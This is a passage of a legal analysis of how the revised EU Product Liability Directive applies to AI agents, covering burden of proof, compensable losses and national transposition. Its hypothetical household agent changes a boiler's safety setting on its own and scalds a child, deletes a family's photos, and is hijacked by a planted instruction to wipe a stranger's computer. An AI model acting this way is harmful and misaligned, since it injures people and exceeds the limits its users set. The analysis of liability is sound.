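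A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective (Recital 30). This could spare claimants a lot of work when the fault is in software that all customers share, but it would help less when the fault is in the notes of one household's agent, because no other copy has them.

### Defects that appear after sale

A maker is not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. This defence works well for ordinary goods, but the directive mostly removes it for software. Under Article 11(2), a maker cannot use it when the defect comes from something within its control: software or an update, a connected service, a lack of updates needed for safety, or a substantial modification. Recital 50 also mentions machine-learning algorithms.

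Under the EU rules, a maker has control if it supplies or authorises a change, or merely if it can send updates. Nearly all agents receive updates, so their makers will rarely be able to argue that the agent was safe on the day of sale, a defence American claimants regularly face.

The rule also partly covers Mayoral-Vilches's camera, which became exploitable although its maker had changed nothing. Under the PLD, a maker that could have sent a security update but did not cannot defend itself by arguing that the danger arose after the sale. But the directive compensates only certain kinds of loss. If a stranger only watches the family through the camera, the owner cannot claim under the directive for the invasion of privacy.

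The directive does not oblige makers to supply updates, but they can be liable for harm that a missing update causes. Liability normally ends ten years after the sale, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A maker that ended support after the CRA's usual five-year minimum, but could still send updates, might therefore remain liable for another five years.

A manufacturer could try to give up control by shutting down its update system, but this would leave its customers worse off. It would also protect the manufacturer only against defects that arose later, not against an unnoticed coding error that was there from the start, even if attackers found it in year seven.

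Recital 40 also treats a product as newly supplied when an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies it. A new ten-year period then begins, and the new rules might apply even to an agent first sold in 2025. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) suggests that even an update after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules. That seems too broad for routine updates, which under recital 58 do not restart the ten years. If an agent changed gradually over months, the parties would also have to agree on a date for the modification.

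### What a victim has to prove

The claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. With an agent, most of the evidence may be on the company's servers. Once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which may mean compiling new documents from raw logs. The company has a similar right to disclosure, so it could ask a family for notes stored on their computer.

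Disclosure covers only evidence that the company has, so a company that keeps few logs has little to hand over. The recitals partly address this by presuming a defect when a product lacks legally required logging. For most agents, that requirement will come from the CRA in December 2027.

Article 10 makes proof easier through presumptions, all of which the company can try to rebut.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
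|---|---|
| The company did not disclose evidence that it had to disclose | The defect |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | The defect |
| An obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage | The defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

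The rule for cases that are excessively difficult to prove probably matters most for learning software. Recital 48 cites machine learning as an example of complexity, and claimants do not have to explain how the AI system works or why it makes their case hard to prove. They only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, whereas national courts often demand a high degree of probability.

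Applying the rule to both defectiveness and causation lowers the standard of proof more than it first appears. Suppose "likely" means more than 50%, and a claimant shows a 70% chance that the agent was defective and a 70% chance that the defect, if it existed, caused the damage. Both elements pass, but the chance that a defect caused the damage is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. The company would have to pay unless it rebutted one of the presumptions, even though it is slightly more likely that no defect caused the damage. This may be fair when the company holds the evidence, but it disadvantages companies that keep good records and still cannot explain what their agent did.

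The presumption about mandatory safety requirements is of limited use because few such requirements cover ordinary agents. The AI Act's detailed requirements are for high-risk systems, and the CRA's do not yet apply to most products. Nannini and colleagues think that software sold on its own probably also falls outside the General Product Safety Regulation. A person harmed by an agent will therefore usually have to show an obvious malfunction or rely on the rule for cases that are difficult to prove.

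### Which losses count

Only natural persons can claim, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim. Article 6 limits the damage to three kinds: death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property; and the destruction or corruption of data. Material losses that follow from these also count, such as income lost during a hospital stay. The new law removes the old rule that victims bear the first €500 of property damage.

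The directive covers property that people use for both work and leisure, because Article 6 excludes only property used exclusively for professional purposes. It does not cover data used even partly for work (Recital 22). If an agent ruins a freelancer's laptop and the files on it, and the freelancer used both for work and leisure, the freelancer can claim for the laptop but not for the files.

Recital 24 of the directive excludes pure economic loss (money lost without any injury, damaged property or destroyed data), invasions of privacy and discrimination. Other laws may still cover these harms, since the directive leaves contract, data protection and fault-based claims untouched.

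The PLD does not cover pure economic loss, such as a trading loss. Nannini and colleagues therefore wrongly conclude that strict liability applies when a financial agent recommends selling because a software bug has fed it outdated data, and the client loses a significant sum. They add that breaching the AI Act's accuracy requirement is strong evidence of a defect. For covered damage, such a breach could even create a presumption of defect, but the requirement applies only to high-risk systems, and investment advice is not on the list of high-risk uses. The client would have to rely on the contract, the rules for investment firms or national negligence law.

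ActuIA describes the limit correctly. It also reports that on 13 October JPMorgan Chase responded to agents that handle money by warning customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details.

### One agent and four accidents

Suppose a company in Munich starts selling a household agent in January 2028. The agent runs on a rented model. It sorts a family's files, controls their hot water, pays their bills and keeps notes on what they like.

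| Accident | Who can claim under the PLD | Against whom | What the claimant would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the only copies of ten years of family photos | The family members who lost them | The company, and the model's supplier if the model was defective | The agent deleted the photos in ordinary use, which is probably an obvious malfunction |
| It learns that the family likes hot baths, raises the temperature and scalds a visiting child | The child, through its parents | The same companies, and perhaps the boiler's maker | The injury, and that a safe agent would have had a temperature limit |
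| It pays a forged invoice for €4,000 | Nobody | Nobody | No proof would be enough |
| An attacker takes it over with a planted instruction and uses it to wipe a stranger's private computer | The stranger | The company, even if nobody finds the attacker | The attack came through this agent, and a security flaw made it possible |

The family with the lost photos could prove its whole case and still receive very little. The directive compensates material loss, such as the cost of recovering the files, but there is no such loss if the family can restore them from a free backup. If the photos are gone for good, most of the loss is sentimental, and national law decides whether it can be compensated. The company might also argue that the family told the agent to free up space. The family could reply that people often give vague instructions, so the agent should have been able to handle this one.

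The injured child has the best claim. It does not matter that the parents never bought the agent or accepted its terms, or that the agent learned its habit after the sale. If the boiler should have blocked a dangerous temperature, its maker is liable as well, and the parents can claim the whole sum from either company.

The directive does not cover the forged invoice, the most ordinary accident of the four. The family could sue for breach of contract, or prove fault under national law without the help the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have offered.

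In the hijacking case, the company cannot reduce the stranger's compensation by blaming the attacker (Article 13). Recital 55 gives someone exploiting a security flaw as an example of this rule. If the family had ignored an update that would have stopped the attack, their carelessness would not reduce the compensation either. The company could argue that it had done its part by releasing the update, but the flaw was probably in the software when the company sold it.

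The stranger's main difficulty would be tracing the attack. The best evidence may be on the family's router, and the directive does not regulate disclosure by people who are not party to the case. If the attacker had copied the stranger's files instead of wiping them, the stranger would have to rely on data protection law. The directive would give no claim to a company that was attacked, as Hugging Face was.

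### Behaviour that nobody could foresee

The most important dispute will probably be over the state-of-the-art defence. A maker escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible, not by what the maker itself knew.

Companies will argue in their defence that nobody could have predicted what an agent would do after a year of keeping notes in one household. Whether this defence succeeds depends on how a court describes the defect. Nobody could have discovered in advance that this agent would raise this boiler to this temperature, but any competent tester could have found before the sale that it could change safety settings based on its own notes. The second, broader description fits recital 32 better, because the first would excuse the very unexpected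 behaviour for which the recital holds makers liable.

Article 11 is also unclear about timing, because it refers to knowledge when the product was sold "or during the period" in which the maker controlled it. If makers can choose, they will choose the day of sale, and the defence will bring back the cut-off that Article 11(2) removes for software. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which suggests that a maker must keep up with new knowledge for as long as it can send updates.

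Cheap AI agents should weaken the defence that a security flaw could not have been discovered. That defence is hard to sustain if an hour's search with a tool anyone can rent would have found the flaw. A maker that does not run such searches could be liable for the flaws they would have found.

### Users who change the agent

A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault, for instance by negligently ignoring updates. But makers have to expect some carelessness, because foreseeable use includes foreseeable lapses of concentration (Recital 31). Designers should probably expect a user to approve an agent's fortieth request of the day without reading it. Someone who disables every safeguard after a clear warning has a weaker claim, although a stranger harmed by the same agent could still claim in full if the agent was defective.

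The rules are harder to apply to tools that users connect. A maker does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or by recommending a brand (Recital 18). If the owner adds another company's door lock and the lock fails, the lock is outside the agent maker's control. The agent may still be defective if it handles foreseeable connections badly, because courts have to consider the products that people will use with it.

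A business that substantially modifies an agent without the maker's involvement, and then supplies it to others, takes over the manufacturer's liability. It can avoid that liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it did not change. A business that fits a new motor to a used washing machine, for example, could show that the fault was in the original door. This defence is harder to use for a consultancy that has retrained an agent's model, because nobody may be able to tell which parts the retraining left unchanged.

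### Free and open-source components

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product, the company, not the volunteers, is liable for its defects (Recital 15). This division is sensible because the company earns the money and can test the component. But a person who downloads a volunteer's agent and runs it at home cannot claim against anyone under the directive.

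Software supplied free of charge still counts as commercial if users provide personal data in exchange and the supplier uses that data for more than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Januschewsky thinks a free tool on a company's website is probably commercial too. A large company that publishes a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services is in a similar position. Treating it like a volunteer would be odd, but the recitals do not cover the case.

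### Which countries have enacted the rules

The directive takes effect in practice only through national laws, and most countries seem likely to miss the deadline of 9 December. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three lawyers at Reed Smith, reviewed all 27 member states in early September. Germany has since passed its law and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky.

| Stage | Countries |
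|---|---|
| Enacted | Hungary, Lithuania, Croatia, Germany |
| Draft law in early September | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Draft published since | Austria, with no government bill in parliament by 4 December |
| First steps, but no published draft in early September | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
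| No known public progress in early September | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Some countries with draft laws may have passed them this autumn, and Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to do so. Sweden will be late even if its bill passes as planned. According to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), a parliamentary committee backed the bill on 19 November, and the law would take effect on 1 January 2027.

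Delay in passing national law matters because a directive binds governments and does not by itself create duties between private parties. If an agent injures somebody in Spain next spring and Spain still has no new law, the victim cannot rely directly on the directive against the company. The court would have to interpret existing Spanish law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the victim might be able to claim compensation from the state.

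National laws will also differ, although the directive mostly forbids stricter or looser rules. Finland has long excluded the state-of-the-art defence and will continue to do so, as the directive allows. The maker of the household agent could therefore use unforeseeable behaviour as a defence in Germany but not in Finland. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the rule on difficult proof, which might let more claimants use it. Lanphear and colleagues doubt that the directive permits this.

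Claimants are expected to file where the rules are most favourable to them. Getting better liability rules this way may be difficult, because EU law normally applies those of the country where the victim lives, if the product was on sale there, whichever court hears the case. Disclosure rules tend to depend on the court, so they give claimants more room for choice.

### How American courts treat AI applications

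The directive defines software as a product, whereas American judges still decide case by case under state law whether it is one. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that a risk-scoring algorithm New Jersey judges used when deciding whom to release before trial was not a product under that state's liability law, partly because it offered information and guidance.

In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, took a different approach to an AI application. A mother had sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, over her son's suicide. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in the chatbot's messages. The ruling came at an early stage, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed it.

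Conway's distinction resembles the directive's distinction between software and information, and it suits agents fairly well. When an agent wipes a disk or opens a lock, the claim is about what the software did, and a company would struggle to present that as the expression of an idea.

American tort law reaches a result similar to the PLD's on pure financial loss, but by a different route, the economic loss rule, which blocks most such claims. The two systems differ more over damage to business property. An American company can generally use product liability law when a defective product damages its other property, provided the court accepts that the software is a product. If an agent wrecks a European company's machines, the company has to claim outside the PLD, usually under its contract or under national rules that require proof of fault.
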